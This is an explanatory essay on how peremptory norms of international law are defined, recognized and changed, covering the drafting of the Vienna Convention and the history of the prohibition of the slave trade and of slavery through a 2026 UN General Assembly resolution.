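# How new peremptory norms of international law emerge, and whether a limit on tolerable values should also be able to change

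## What is a peremptory norm?

A peremptory norm (in Latin *jus cogens*, "compelling law") is a rule of international law that states cannot set aside by agreement. The bans on slavery, genocide and torture are examples. A treaty that conflicts with such a rule is void, even if the parties signed it freely.

None of these bans has always had that rank. The Netherlands once made an agreement with the Saramaka, a community in Suriname, that required the Saramaka to capture escaped slaves and return them to slavery. Such an agreement was lawful at the time. In 1993 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that the agreement, if it counted as a treaty, would be void because of a peremptory norm that had emerged since. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law, cites the case in *Peremptory norms of general international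 law (jus cogens)* (2022), its restatement of the subject.

Anyone who sets a limit on tolerable values, including a limit on which values may claim a share of the long-term future, also has to decide whether to leave it open to revision. International law has had to answer this question for its peremptory norms, the prohibitions that no agreement may override. The law is the easier case, so we examine it first.

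### How rules bind states, and how states get out of them

States make most international law through treaties and custom. A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that join it. Customary international law forms without a signed agreement, when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. Lawyers call this acceptance *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires or permits the practice. If governments send each other condolences for centuries but no one believes the law requires it, no customary rule forms.

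Custom is the main part of general international law, the body of rules that bind all states. In a 1969 judgment on the North Sea continental shelf, the International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, said that such rules "must have equal force for all members of the international community". The Court also explained that a treaty may record an existing customary rule, help an emerging one become established, or start a practice that states later follow as law. A ban that begins in a treaty can therefore come to bind states that never joined the treaty.

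States can avoid being bound by an ordinary rule of customary law in two ways. The first is derogation, in which some states agree to set a general rule aside among themselves. For example, two neighbours may agree to admit each other's fishing boats to waters that custom reserves for the coastal state. Their agreement then governs between them, while the general rule still applies to everyone else. The second is to object to a customary rule openly and consistently while it is still forming. Lawyers call a state that does this a persistent objector, and the rule does not bind it. Both ways reflect the idea that law among states comes from their consent.

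That idea works well for fishing rights but badly when two governments agree to trade in slaves or invade a third country, because the people who would be harmed have no part in the agreement. States cannot opt out of peremptory norms in either way. The International Law Commission explains the norms' special position by their content, saying that they "reflect and protect fundamental values of the international community", apply universally and rank above other rules. It adds that these values "are not static and may evolve over time".

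Haque (2022) reads the Commission's commentaries as deriving the higher rank and universal application of peremptory norms from non-derogability, the fact that states cannot contract out of them. The Commission's statement that universal application "flows from non-derogability" supports his reading. Haque argues that the norms' moral function explains both features better. The disagreement affects when a new peremptory norm emerges. A prohibition might deserve the rank well before governments notice if moral function confers it, but if the rank depends on which agreements states will allow each other to make, it begins when enough states hold that no agreement may override the prohibition.

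### The definition, phrase by phrase

The working definition of a peremptory norm comes from Article 53 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which makes a treaty void if it conflicts with such a norm when the parties conclude it. The article defines a peremptory norm as a norm of general international law that the international community of states as a whole accepts and recognizes as permitting no derogation, and that only a later norm of general international law with the same character can modify. The drafters wrote this definition only for the purposes of the Convention, but governments and courts now use it far beyond treaty law, and the International Law Commission adopted it almost word for word in 2022.

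Each phrase does some work:

- "General international law" means rules with equal force for all states. It excludes a rule that holds only between two countries or within one region.
- "Accepted and recognized" is a single requirement, despite the two verbs. The drafters borrowed the pair from the Statute of the International Court of Justice, which uses "accepted" for custom and "recognized" for treaties and for general principles of law. A peremptory norm could in theory grow out of any of these sources. In practice it is nearly always custom.
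- "The international community of States as a whole" leaves the decision to states. Canada suggested counting international and non-governmental organizations too, and the Commission declined; such bodies may supply context, and they may help to shape the underlying values, but their views do not count towards acceptance.
- "No derogation" concerns agreements. It does not mean that nobody breaks the rule. Governments still torture people, and the ban keeps its rank, because they do so in breach of the law and cannot make it lawful by treaty.
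- The last phrase, on modification, keeps apart two things that sound alike. Derogation is an opt-out by some states; modification alters or replaces the rule for all of them. The definition forbids the first and allows the second, although it is far from obvious how states could build a replacement while the old norm voids every agreement against it.

The Commission rejects some lawyers' reading of the sentence, in which "accepted and recognized" describes general international law and "no derogation" must be proved separately. States accept general international law by definition, so the first requirement would add nothing. Non-derogability follows from a norm's peremptory rank, so it cannot also be the proof of that rank.

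Italy's delegates at the United Nations once made a complaint that is harder to answer. They called the definition tautological. Under it, a norm is peremptory if states regard it as peremptory. The definition explains how to recognize a peremptory norm but does not specify what sort of conduct deserves such a ban.

### The two-step test

In 2022 the International Law Commission turned the definition into a two-step test. Anyone claiming that a norm is peremptory must show first that it is a norm of general international law, and then that the international community of states as a whole accepts and recognizes it as peremptory. Both steps require evidence, and the importance of the norm is not enough for either.

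In *Buell v. Mitchell* (2001), a US federal appeals court rejected the claim that international law contains a peremptory ban on the death penalty. It counted 61 countries, about 32 percent, that had abolished the penalty completely. The claim failed at the first step because the court found no customary ban that could become peremptory.

The second step requires acceptance by "a very large and representative majority of States". A simple majority is not enough, but unanimity is not required, so a small group of states cannot block a norm, and the norm binds them once it exists. The Commission gives no figure. It considers which states accept the norm as well as how many, and it requires acceptance "across regions, legal systems and cultures". This is sensible, but it leaves plenty of room to argue about whether a given norm has become peremptory.

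Anything that shows whether states regard a norm as peremptory can count as evidence, including their constitutions and statutes, the rulings of their courts, diplomatic letters, legal opinions, public statements, the treaties they join and the resolutions they vote for. A resolution carries less weight if many states abstained or explained their votes in narrow terms, and a treaty carries less if few states ratified it or many attached reservations. No single document is decisive. Judgments of international courts and the writings of scholars are only "subsidiary means", which help identify and weigh states' views but do not themselves express them.

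Lawyers use the same kinds of documents to prove custom, but to prove that a norm is peremptory, the documents must show that states think no treaty could permit the conduct, not just that they consider it unlawful. In 2012, in a case between Belgium and Senegal, the International Court of Justice held that the prohibition of torture is part of customary international law and "has become a peremptory norm". It cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the Geneva Conventions, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a General Assembly resolution of 1975, the domestic law of almost all states, and the regular denunciation of torture in national and international forums. The Commission uses the passage as an example of how to prove acceptance. But the Court introduced this material as proof of practice and *opinio juris*, which belong to the first step, and the passage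 contains no separate argument for the second. Judges seem inclined to assume that a ban with such wide support is peremptory.

### The Commission's list of eight

The annex to the Commission's conclusions lists eight peremptory norms. Six prohibit slavery, torture, genocide, aggression, crimes against humanity, and racial discrimination and apartheid. The other two are the right of self-determination and the basic rules of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict).

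The International Law Commission drew its list of eight norms from its own earlier work, and it says plainly that it did not put them through the two-step test. When the special rapporteur, Dire Tladi, proposed a list in 2019, the Commission moved it to an annex and confined it to norms it had already called peremptory, according to *Peremptory norms of general international law (Jus cogens)*, the Commission's short history of the project. The list is incomplete even as a record of that earlier work. It omits piracy and the sovereign equality of states, which the Commission mentioned in 1966, and obligations against massive pollution of the atmosphere or the seas, which it included in 1976.

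Critics objected to the draft list for opposite reasons. The Dutch government saw "no added value" in having one. Völkerrechtsblog's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* called it the "Achilles' heel" of the whole study, because reliably identifying particular norms was exactly what the Commission could have contributed. The second criticism seems stronger. Courts and scholars rely on the Commission to identify peremptory norms, so a list that repeats its older statements risks becoming evidence for itself. Still, there is little sign of doubt about the core entries, and the disagreement is over their exact scope. The conclusions are not binding law, and the International Law Commission records that in December 2022 the United Nations General Assembly postponed its consideration of them to a later session.

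### Four things that are easy to confuse

The terms "peremptory norm," "universal ban" and "crime against international law" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably.

| Status | The question it answers | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Customary ban | Does general practice, accepted as law, forbid the conduct? | It binds states without a treaty, but some may contract out among themselves |
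| International crime | Does international law make individuals criminally liable? | A person can face trial and punishment |
| Obligation *erga omnes* ("towards all") | To whom does a state owe the duty? | Any state may hold the offender responsible, even one that suffered no harm |
| Peremptory norm | May states agree otherwise? | A conflicting treaty is void |

The Gambia's case against Myanmar shows the effect of the third status. The Gambia, in West Africa, was not specially affected by the genocide it alleged in Myanmar. But the International Court of Justice held in 2022 that it could bring the case, because every party to the Genocide Convention has an interest in seeing the others comply. In that case, the parties to one treaty owed the duty to each other. The International Law Commission applies the same principle to duties that states owe to the international community as a whole.

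In the Commission's view, all peremptory norms create obligations *erga omnes*, but not all obligations *erga omnes* come from peremptory norms. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found that duties to preserve the environment of the high seas and the deep seabed are *erga omnes*. The Commission uses them as an example of duties that can be *erga omnes* whether or not they are peremptory. Such a duty may let a distant state complain about a polluter even if the duty cannot void a treaty.

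Whether a norm is peremptory is a separate question from whether a person can be prosecuted for breaching it. Self-determination is on the list of eight, but there is no crime of that name for which a person could be tried. Where a peremptory norm forbids a crime, as with genocide, the Commission leaves open how the norm's status affects the immunity of officials or the powers of national courts. In a 2006 case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda, the International Court of Justice held that the peremptory status of the ban on genocide could not by itself give the Court jurisdiction.

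The ban on torture shows that a prohibition can be binding under customary law without being peremptory. If the ban "has become" peremptory, as the Court put it in 2012, then there was an earlier period when custom forbade torture but the ban did not yet have that higher rank. A state that tortured during that period broke the law, but the ban would not have voided a treaty that allowed torture.

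### Four ways the set can change

The body of peremptory norms can change in four ways. A new norm can emerge, and under Article 64 of the Vienna Convention, existing treaties that conflict with it are void from then on. An existing norm can widen to cover more conduct or narrow to cover less. It can also lapse, either by becoming ordinary custom, which states may contract out of, or by ceasing to be law at all.

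It is hard to tell whether a peremptory norm has widened or narrowed, because these norms have no official text. In 1966 the International Law Commission gave the trade in slaves as its example, but by 2001 it was referring to slavery itself, which looks like a widening. Over the same years, its standard example on war changed from the prohibition of the use of force to the prohibition of aggression. This suggests a narrowing, since aggression normally means only the graver uses of force. Neither change in wording proves that the law changed. The Commission says it reused its earlier phrases without trying to define what each norm covers.

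Lapse is the least clear of the four. The definition allows a later norm to modify an earlier one, but it does not address what happens when states gradually stop accepting a norm and never replace it.

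## How did states agree at Vienna that some rules bind every treaty?

The International Law Commission worked on the definition in Article 53 from 1953 to 1966, and governments then revised it at a conference in Vienna in the spring of 1968 and the spring of 1969. Almost every government there accepted that some treaties are void because of what the parties have agreed to do, but they disagreed about how to identify those treaties and who would decide.

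### An old idea with little practice behind it

Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century Swiss jurist, held that part of the law of nations is immutable and that states cannot release each other from it by treaty. In the nineteenth century, most international lawyers came to derive law from the will of states, which left less room for such limits. Otfried Nippold, who shared this newer view, still thought that a treaty permitting slavery would be invalid, though he based this on existing treaties and not on morality. In *First report on jus cogens*, Tladi (2016) traces this history and finds many writers who asserted that some treaties are forbidden, but little sign that governments had acted on the idea.

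In 1934 Walther Schücking, a judge of the Permanent Court of International Justice (the predecessor of the International Court of Justice), argued that states could create *jus cogens* by agreeing on certain rules and promising that no smaller group among them would alter those rules. He held that any later act that broke the promise would be void. Alfred Verdross, an Austrian lawyer, argued on moral grounds in a 1937 article that no legal order can admit treaties that obviously contradict the ethics of its community. He later sat on the International Law Commission and said that the article had influenced its drafts.

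Schücking's version is easier to apply because one can look up what states promised, but it binds only the states that made the promise. Verdross's version could bind every state, but it does not settle who decides what the community's ethics require, and much of the argument at Vienna was about that question.

### Three rapporteurs and their drafts

The Commission assigns each subject to a member, called the special rapporteur, who proposes texts for the others to debate. Hersch Lauterpacht, Gerald Fitzmaurice and then Humphrey Waldock held this post for the law of treaties.

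Lauterpacht's 1953 draft made a treaty void if performing it involved an act illegal under international law and if the International Court of Justice declared it void. Read literally, the first condition would have stopped states from contracting out of any customary rule, including the fishing rules they regularly set aside. Lauterpacht therefore explained that he meant only conflicts with "overriding principles", which he called principles of international public policy.

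Fitzmaurice brought the term *jus cogens* into the project in 1958. He distinguished rules that states may vary among themselves from rules of an "absolute and non-rejectable character". Under his scheme, only a conflict with an absolute rule made a treaty void. Waldock kept the distinction in 1963. His draft voided a treaty if its object or execution infringed a general rule with the character of *jus cogens*, and he stressed that such rules were exceptional. The text the Commission finished in 1966 no longer made invalidity depend on a ruling by the Court.

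The debate on Waldock's draft also produced an early version of the clause on change. Herbert Briggs, the American member, questioned the Latin term and suggested "peremptory norm" instead, one that permits no derogation "except by a subsequently accepted norm of general international law". The Commission's 1966 text separated the ban on derogation from the rule on change, as Article 53 still does, although the drafters had not yet settled what any of the norms were.

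The Commission also declined to list the norms. Guan (2017), in *Jus Cogens*, quotes its reasoning from 1963. International law was developing quickly and there was no accepted criterion for a peremptory norm, so it was prudent to state the rule in general terms and let state practice and international tribunals work out its content. In 1966 the Commission added that naming some norms might mislead readers about the ones it left out, and that a proper list would require a long study of subjects outside the law of treaties.

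Guan thinks the Commission abdicated its role and left the doctrine too vague to bind anyone. This seems too harsh, because the Commission has since reworded its own standard examples, and a list fixed in 1966 would have tied the law to the earlier wording. The worry about omissions has also lasted. When the Commission returned to the subject in 2014, the Nordic governments warned that a list could demote equally important rules it left out.

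When governments commented on the drafts, only Luxembourg opposed the principle. It argued that morality and public policy can void a contract inside a state because the state has authorities to say what they require, whereas no political or judicial body could impose standards of justice on all states. Tladi reads the other comments as overwhelming support. Grigory Tunkin, a Soviet international lawyer, thought the replies of the United States, Britain and France showed that they were really against the article. Both readings are possible, because a government gives up little by endorsing a principle whose content is unsettled.

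### Who pressed for the article

Socialist countries and developing nations gave peremptory norms the firmest support at Vienna, according to *Conflict of Treaty Provisions with a Peremptory Norm of General International Law* (Scheuner, 1969), written between the two sessions. Supporters welcomed a limit on state sovereignty and thought international law should have higher and lower rules, as domestic law does. Some also wanted a way out of old agreements that later law had overtaken. Andreas Jacovides, the delegate of Cyprus, called *jus cogens* a "dynamic and living" concept.

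A paper published by AALCO, the legal consultative organization of Asian and African states, argued that a treaty setting up a colonial regime would be void under the article. It also argued that a similar treaty from before the United Nations would have become invalid after a United Nations resolution.

The Zurich and London agreements, which set the terms of Cypriot independence, probably influenced the positions of both Cyprus and Turkey on peremptory norms. Jacovides wrote an essay on peremptory norms and these agreements. At Vienna, Turkey, which was a party to the agreements, called the notion of *jus cogens* entirely new and refused to support the article.

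A government could also support the article without respecting the norms. The Soviet delegation made a particular point of defending non-interference as a peremptory norm. In August 1968, three months after the first session closed, Soviet troops occupied Czechoslovakia, which had supported the article too.

### What the doubters feared

France's delegate accepted the principle, although France had a reputation as the article's main opponent. He said that *jus cogens* expressed what people of all nationalities held sacrosanct, namely respect for the rights of the human person. He objected that the text gave no way to recognize a peremptory norm and provided no court to check a state's claim about one.

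Other Western governments shared this concern. The United States said that a state could not escape a treaty by suddenly announcing its own idea of a higher morality. West Germany compared the article to a penal code that punishes crimes without saying which acts are crimes. Australia thought it wrong to include the article without a list or a clear definition. Outside the West, Madagascar, independent since 1960, also warned of damage to *pacta sunt servanda*, the rule that states must keep their treaties.

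Lebanon's delegate replied that a state looking for a pretext could misuse any rule of international law. This was a fair point, but a rule that voids an entire treaty is a more useful pretext than most. Bulgaria's delegate said that no major principle had ever had to wait for a complete list of its applications.

Finland proposed an amendment that would have invalidated only the clauses of a treaty that conflicted with a peremptory norm, so that the rest could stay in force. Scheuner supported the idea with the example of a trade treaty that also regulates the position of foreigners and, by oversight, conflicts with a rule protecting human rights. Without the amendment, a government that no longer wanted the treaty could use that one flaw years later to cancel all of it. Most delegations firmly opposed the amendment, some because they thought a conflict with a peremptory norm was too serious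 for a partial remedy, and Finland withdrew it.

Chile made a similar attempt in 1969 to change the rule on new peremptory norms, which became Article 64. Under its amendment, recorded in the United Nations' *Proposals and Amendments submitted to the Plenary Conference* (1969), an older treaty that conflicted with a new norm would no longer have become void automatically. States could only have objected to it "with a view to its termination". In the final text, such a treaty still becomes void automatically.

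### How "as a whole" entered the text

Britain proposed that states define the peremptory norms from time to time in protocols to the Convention. This would have given the norms a written text and a formal procedure for changing it, but Britain withdrew the proposal. The United States proposed wording that would count only norms that the world's legal systems recognize in common. The Committee of the Whole, where all the delegations discussed the articles before the final plenary votes, rejected this wording by 57 votes to 24, with 7 abstentions.

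The Committee did accept another American change, which added the words "at the time of its conclusion". Article 53 therefore covers only treaties that conflict with a peremptory norm from the start, and Article 64 covers later conflicts.

Finland, Greece and Spain proposed an amendment that stressed recognition by the international community. The Drafting Committee took it into account in writing the present text, under which "the international community of States as a whole" must accept and recognize the norm. The committee's chairman, Mustafa Yasseen of Iraq, explained that "as a whole" required only a very large majority of states, so one state, or a very small number of states, could not block a norm by refusing to accept it.

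Scheuner took the same words to mean that a norm must be universally recognized and express a conviction common to all nations. Strictly requiring universal recognition would have let South Africa veto a peremptory ban on apartheid, whereas under Yasseen's reading the ban could have become peremptory despite South Africa's objection. The Commission's modern test follows Yasseen's reading.

Article 53 specifies whose acceptance counts, but not how much is enough. Scheuner immediately saw the difficulty this creates, since whether Article 53 or Article 64 applies to a treaty depends on when the norm became peremptory, and the Convention gives no method for finding that date.

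### The bargain over the Court

The governments that feared abuse wanted a judge to rule on claims that a treaty was void, because otherwise a state could declare its own treaty void and nobody could overrule it. The 1966 draft did not provide for courts or arbitrators, and many of the newer states refused to accept compulsory jurisdiction. Scheuner called the outcome of the first session a setback for international adjudication.

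Before the second session, an Asian-African sub-committee looked for a compromise on compulsory dispute settlement. One option, according to AALCO, was a separate optional protocol that would still let states exclude particular procedures. Switzerland went much further and proposed that any party to a dispute over any article of the Convention could take it to the International Court of Justice. A narrower article, covering disputes over invalidating, terminating or suspending treaties, won a majority in the Committee of the Whole but fell short of the two-thirds it needed in the plenary.

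Ten African and Arab states then put forward a package: Ghana, Ivory Coast, Kenya, Kuwait, Lebanon, Morocco, Nigeria, Sudan, Tunisia and Tanzania. It consisted of a draft declaration, a new article and a draft resolution, which appear as a single proposal in the United Nations (1971) volume of conference documents. There was something in it for each side:

- The new article became Article 66. Under paragraph (a), a party to a dispute about a peremptory norm under Article 53 or 64 can submit it to the International Court of Justice for a decision. Disputes over other grounds of invalidity, such as fraud, go only to conciliation, which does not bind the parties.
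- The declaration favoured universal participation in the Convention. Many Asian and African governments had sponsored a demand that all states should have the right to join general treaties, and AALCO records this as the other contested item before the 1969 session.
- The resolution concerned conciliation under Article 66, whose costs would fall on the United Nations budget. In November 1969 a delegate was still complaining that members not bound by the article would have to pay, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee, 1157th Meeting* (1969).

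The doubters accepted an undefined rule in return for paragraph (a), which partly revived Lauterpacht's idea of 1953. Under his draft, a treaty was not void until the Court declared it so, whereas under the Convention a treaty is void because it conflicts with the norm, and the Court decides only if a party brings the dispute to it.

On 22 May 1969 the conference adopted the whole Convention by 79 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions (*Convention on the Law of Treaties*, 1969). France voted against.

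### Did the article unsettle treaties?

Treaties have not been cancelled in large numbers. Tladi notes that scholars have written about *jus cogens* far more than states have used it, and the United States opposed his project partly because the proposal for it cited so few examples of state practice. Even the Saramaka ruling was hypothetical. The usual criticism has reversed since 1968. Guan argues that the doctrine has faded into near irrelevance, whereas the French delegation feared the opposite.

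The reason the feared abuse did not happen is less clear. The prospect of a case before the Court may have deterred weak claims, but paragraph (a) applies only between parties to the Convention, so it cannot explain why other states held back. A simpler explanation is that governments seldom put an agreement to enslave people or conquer a neighbour in writing, so there are few treaties to void. The count of voided treaties also leaves out any that the rule deterred governments from making, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

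## How did slavery become a prohibition without exceptions?

Governments once routinely made written agreements to trade in slaves. In 1713 Spain gave Britain the *asiento*, the exclusive contract to supply Spain's American colonies with enslaved Africans. The treaty specified 4,800 *piezas de Indias* a year for thirty years. A *pieza* was a unit of account equal to one healthy adult man, and traders counted women, children and the old as fractions. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration of the Trafficking of Enslaved Africans and Racialized Chattel Enslavement* (2026) traces the unit to a Portuguese commercial standard of 1513 and the Spanish contract system to 1518.

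International law protected the slave trade like any other commerce. Disputes over the *asiento* helped cause a war between Britain and Spain in 1739, and each side accused the other of cheating. The Dutch made their treaty with the Saramaka in the same period, in 1762.

### The first bans

Britain's Parliament banned the slave trade on 25 March 1807. The United States Congress had passed a similar law three weeks earlier, and it took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. Denmark had acted before either, with a 1792 decree that took effect in 1803.

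These laws banned the trade, meaning the purchase, transport and import of people, but not slavery itself. A woman enslaved in Jamaica or Virginia in 1807 remained enslaved, and so did her children. The laws also could not bind foreigners. Spanish and Portuguese ships could keep carrying captives to planters in Cuba and Brazil, while British planters could no longer import them. Britain therefore had a commercial reason as well as a moral one to want a general ban.

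On 8 February 1815, at the Congress of Vienna, eight European powers declared the slave trade repugnant to the principles of humanity and universal morality. They said they wished to end it, but let each government choose its own date for doing so.

### Immoral but lawful

Two judges soon had to decide whether a declaration like that had changed the law.

*Le Louis* was a French ship that left Martinique in 1816 to buy slaves in Africa. A British colonial vessel captured it after a fight, and a court in Sierra Leone condemned it. Sir William Scott, judge of the High Court of Admiralty in London, gave the ship back on appeal in 1817. He accepted that suppressing the trade was a worthy aim. But he said a judge had to apply the law and not his own moral feelings, and that the law of nations rested on what nations did. Nearly all nations had carried on the trade, and several still did.

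Scott then concluded that Britain had no right to stop the ship. States are equal on the open sea, so in peacetime no navy may search another state's ships unless they are pirates. Slave traders were not legally pirates, because they did not attack the shipping of all nations. If France had banned the trade, enforcing the ban was up to France. Scott also warned that if one navy claimed a right of search for a good cause, other navies would soon claim the same right for their own causes.

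The American case involved about 280 Africans aboard the *Antelope*, which a US revenue cutter seized off Florida in 1820. A privateer had taken them from Spanish, Portuguese and American slavers, and Spain's and Portugal's consuls claimed most of them as their countrymen's property. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that the slave trade was contrary to the law of nature, since everyone has a right to the fruits of their own labour. He still held it lawful among nations, because the test was usage and long usage had sanctioned the trade. Any state could give it up, but none could impose that choice on another, because "Russia and Geneva have equal rights". The Portuguese claim failed because no real owner was identified. In the end, fewer than forty people went to the Spanish claimants as slaves, and more than a hundred went to Liberia as free people.

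In 1822 Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice sitting in a lower court, had held in *La Jeune Eugénie* that the slave trade violated the law of nations because that law included plain principles of justice. Marshall's judgment displaced this view. In England in 1820, a Spanish slave trader won damages, including the value of the slaves, from a British officer who had seized his ship.

Scott and Marshall were in effect applying the first step of the modern test, and in 1817 and 1825 general practice plainly did not forbid the trade. One can still object to whose practice they counted. Marshall mentioned Africa only to say that captives in war were still enslaved there. The UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination's *General recommendation No. 40 on reparatory justice* cites African leaders who objected from the start, among them Nzinga Mbemba of Kongo, who wrote to the king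 of Portugal in the sixteenth century. The objection has merit, but other African rulers sold captives, so a fuller count would probably have shown that African practice was divided.

### Search treaties and mixed courts

After *Le Louis*, Britain could stop a foreign slave ship in peacetime only with the consent of the ship's government. It sought that consent through treaties. In 1817, Portugal agreed to mutual search and to a ban on the slave trade north of the equator. Spain agreed the same year to ban the trade completely from 1820, in return for £400,000. The Netherlands signed a treaty in 1818.

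The treaties set up courts in Sierra Leone, Havana, Rio de Janeiro and Suriname. Each had one judge from Britain and one from the treaty partner. If the judges disagreed, they drew lots to choose an arbitrator from one side or the other. There was no appeal. If the court condemned a ship, the two governments shared the proceeds of its sale and the captives received certificates of freedom. At first the courts could condemn only ships with slaves on board, so some captains landed or drowned their captives when a patrol came into view. Later treaties let the courts condemn a ship for its equipment, such as shackles or far more water casks than its crew could need.

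Britain used force when it could not get consent. Parliament authorized the seizure of Portuguese slave ships in 1839 and Brazilian ones in 1845, over the protests of both governments. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian ports to seize slave ships, and within months Brazil passed a law against the trade that it actually enforced. The United States refused to let British officers search its ships until 1862. By then nearly every maritime state had a treaty or a law against the trade. Customary law forms from this sort of practice, though Britain had obtained some of it through payment and some through coercion.

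Jenny Martinez, in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of International Human Rights Law* (2012), argues from the records of the mixed courts that these were the first international human rights courts. They heard more than 600 cases and freed nearly 80,000 people, but about three million captives left Africa after 1807, so the courts reached fewer than 3 percent of them. In Cuba and Brazil, officials hired out many of the freed people on terms close to slavery. Philip Alston, reviewing the book in 2013, doubted that modern human rights law descends so directly from these courts. The courts ruled on ships, as wartime prize courts did, and the captives were not parties. Martinez's narrower claim seems secure: states agreed to let an international court free people whom their own subjects claimed to own.

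In a 1999 article, *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that some 5,000 Britons, mostly sailors, died in it. Most of the cost is an estimate of economic loss, chiefly in sugar, where British colonies without new slaves lost ground to Cuba and Brazil. Naval spending and payments to other governments make up the rest. They conclude that self-interest cannot explain the campaign, and attribute it to religious reformers in Britain whose votes governments needed.

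Kaufmann and Pape's estimate of the cost depends on how British sugar would have fared with the trade still open, which nobody knows. Britain also taxed foreign sugar heavily until the 1840s, so some of what consumers lost went to British planters and stayed in the country. An older school of thought also doubts Britain's motive. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that abolition came when the West Indian economy was in decline and British capital had better uses. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still growing in 1807, and his trade figures are hard to dispute. Even if the true cost was half of what Kaufmann and Pape calculated, Britain paid a good deal for a policy that mainly benefited foreigners.

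### From the trade to slavery itself

States that banned the trade were slow to free the people they already held.

| State | Banned the trade | Abolished slavery |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1807 | 1833, in most colonies |
| United States | 1808 | 1865 |
| Netherlands | 1814 | 1863, in its Caribbean colonies |
| France | 1818 | 1848 |
| Spain | 1820, by treaty | 1886, in Cuba |
| Brazil | 1831, and effectively in 1850 | 1888 |

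Britain paid its slave owners £20 million in compensation and paid nothing to the people it freed. Other countries abolished slavery much later: Ethiopia in 1942, Saudi Arabia in 1962, Oman in 1970 and Mauritania in 1981. Mauritania made slaveholding a crime only in 2007.

The treaties followed the same order. In the Berlin Act of 1885, which set rules for European colonization in Africa, the signatories said that the principles of international law that they recognized forbade trading in slaves. In the Brussels Act of 1890, seventeen states agreed to enforce the ban by setting up stations in the African interior, restricting imports of firearms and allowing searches of small vessels in a zone off East Africa. The Act left each state to decide its own law on slavery itself, and the inland stations suited governments that were conquering the continent.

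The 1926 Slavery Convention was the first general treaty against slavery itself. It defines slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises any or all of the powers of ownership. The parties promised to suppress the slave trade, but to end slavery only "progressively and as soon as possible". A supplementary convention of 1956 extended this promise of gradual abolition to debt bondage, serfdom and the sale of brides.

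The human rights texts drop this gradualism. The Universal Declaration of 1948 provides that no one shall be held in slavery, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 repeats this as a binding duty. The Covenant allows some exceptions to its ban on forced labour, including prison work and military service, but none to its ban on slavery. Governments may not suspend the ban even in a national emergency. Lawyers call such a right "non-derogable", but Article 53 uses the idea of derogation in a different sense. A bar on suspending a right in an emergency is good evidence that the right is a peremptory norm, but it does not by itself show that two states could not agree to set the right aside.

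### When did the ban become peremptory?

In the *Barcelona Traction* judgment of 1970, the International Court of Justice named protection from slavery among the duties that a state owes to the international community as a whole, known as duties *erga omnes*. In that case, Belgium had sued Spain on behalf of shareholders in an electricity company and lost because the company was Canadian. The Court mentioned slavery as an example of a duty that every state may enforce, unlike the duties Belgium relied on. It did not use the term *jus cogens*, and a duty can be *erga omnes* without being peremptory. The judgment is therefore weaker evidence that the prohibition of slavery is peremptory than its frequent citation suggests.

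The International Law Commission gave the ban on the slave trade as an example of a peremptory norm in 1966, and later the ban on slavery itself. These examples are more direct evidence, though they come from experts and not from governments. In 2025, the American Society of International Law (ASIL) published an argument for a resolution that names both bans as peremptory.

No document records when the bans on the slave trade and slavery became peremptory norms. A reasonable estimate is that the ban on the trade had that status by the late 1960s, when governments were negotiating Article 53 with the Commission's example in front of them, and that the ban on slavery gained it then or soon after. A few states still allowed slavery at home in those years, but a norm can become peremptory if a very large majority of states accept it as such.

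The ban on the slave trade is older than the ban on slavery, but international criminal law has been slower to cover it. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, lists enslavement as a crime against humanity but does not list the slave trade separately, which ASIL describes as a gap in accountability. According to The Round Table, the treaty's members are due to vote in December 2026 on an amendment to add the slave trade.

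### Does the ban reach backwards?

On 25 March 2026 the General Assembly declared the trafficking and racialized chattel enslavement of Africans "the gravest crime against humanity". Ghana led the negotiations. The resolution passed by 123 votes to 3, with 52 abstentions (PassBlue, *A UN Resolution Urging Reparatory Justice Wins Backing Without Western Support*, 2026). The United States, Israel and Argentina voted against it. All 27 members of the European Union abstained, along with Britain, Canada and Japan, while Russia and China voted in favour.

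Much of the debate was about the word "gravest". Liechtenstein's legal adviser, Crepet (2026), speaking also for Iceland and Switzerland, said in *Explanation of Vote on UN General Assembly A/80/L.48* that this ranking of crimes had no basis in international law. Simpson (2026) also objected to a hierarchy of crimes in *New Zealand's Explanation of Vote*.

Paragraph 4 of the resolution is more important for the history of peremptory norms. In it the Assembly recognized that the trafficking and enslavement of Africans "constitute violations of jus cogens". This could mean that such conduct would violate a peremptory norm today, which almost nobody disputes. It could also mean that the trade violated a peremptory norm while it was going on, from the fifteenth century to the nineteenth, in which case states might owe reparations for it. Governments had chosen their words more carefully at a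 UN conference in Durban in 2001, where they declared that slavery and the slave trade are a crime against humanity and "should always have ...".

The abstaining governments relied on the intertemporal rule, under which the lawfulness of an act depends on the law in force when it happened. In the fullest statement of this position, Britain's Kariuki said in *UK Explanation of Vote* that no recognized source of international law contained a prohibition on slavery or the slave trade until the twentieth century, and that talk of "continuing harms" could not get round this. The United States denied any legal right to reparations for acts that were lawful at the time. Germany likewise objected to retroactive application (Permanent Mission of Germany to the UN, *German Explanation of Vote on Resolution A/80/L.48*, 2026). Japan raised a different concern, that the resolution's language could suggest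 an expansion of the notion of *jus cogens* (Kawahara, *Explanation of Vote by Mr. KAWAHARA Kazutaka*, 2026).

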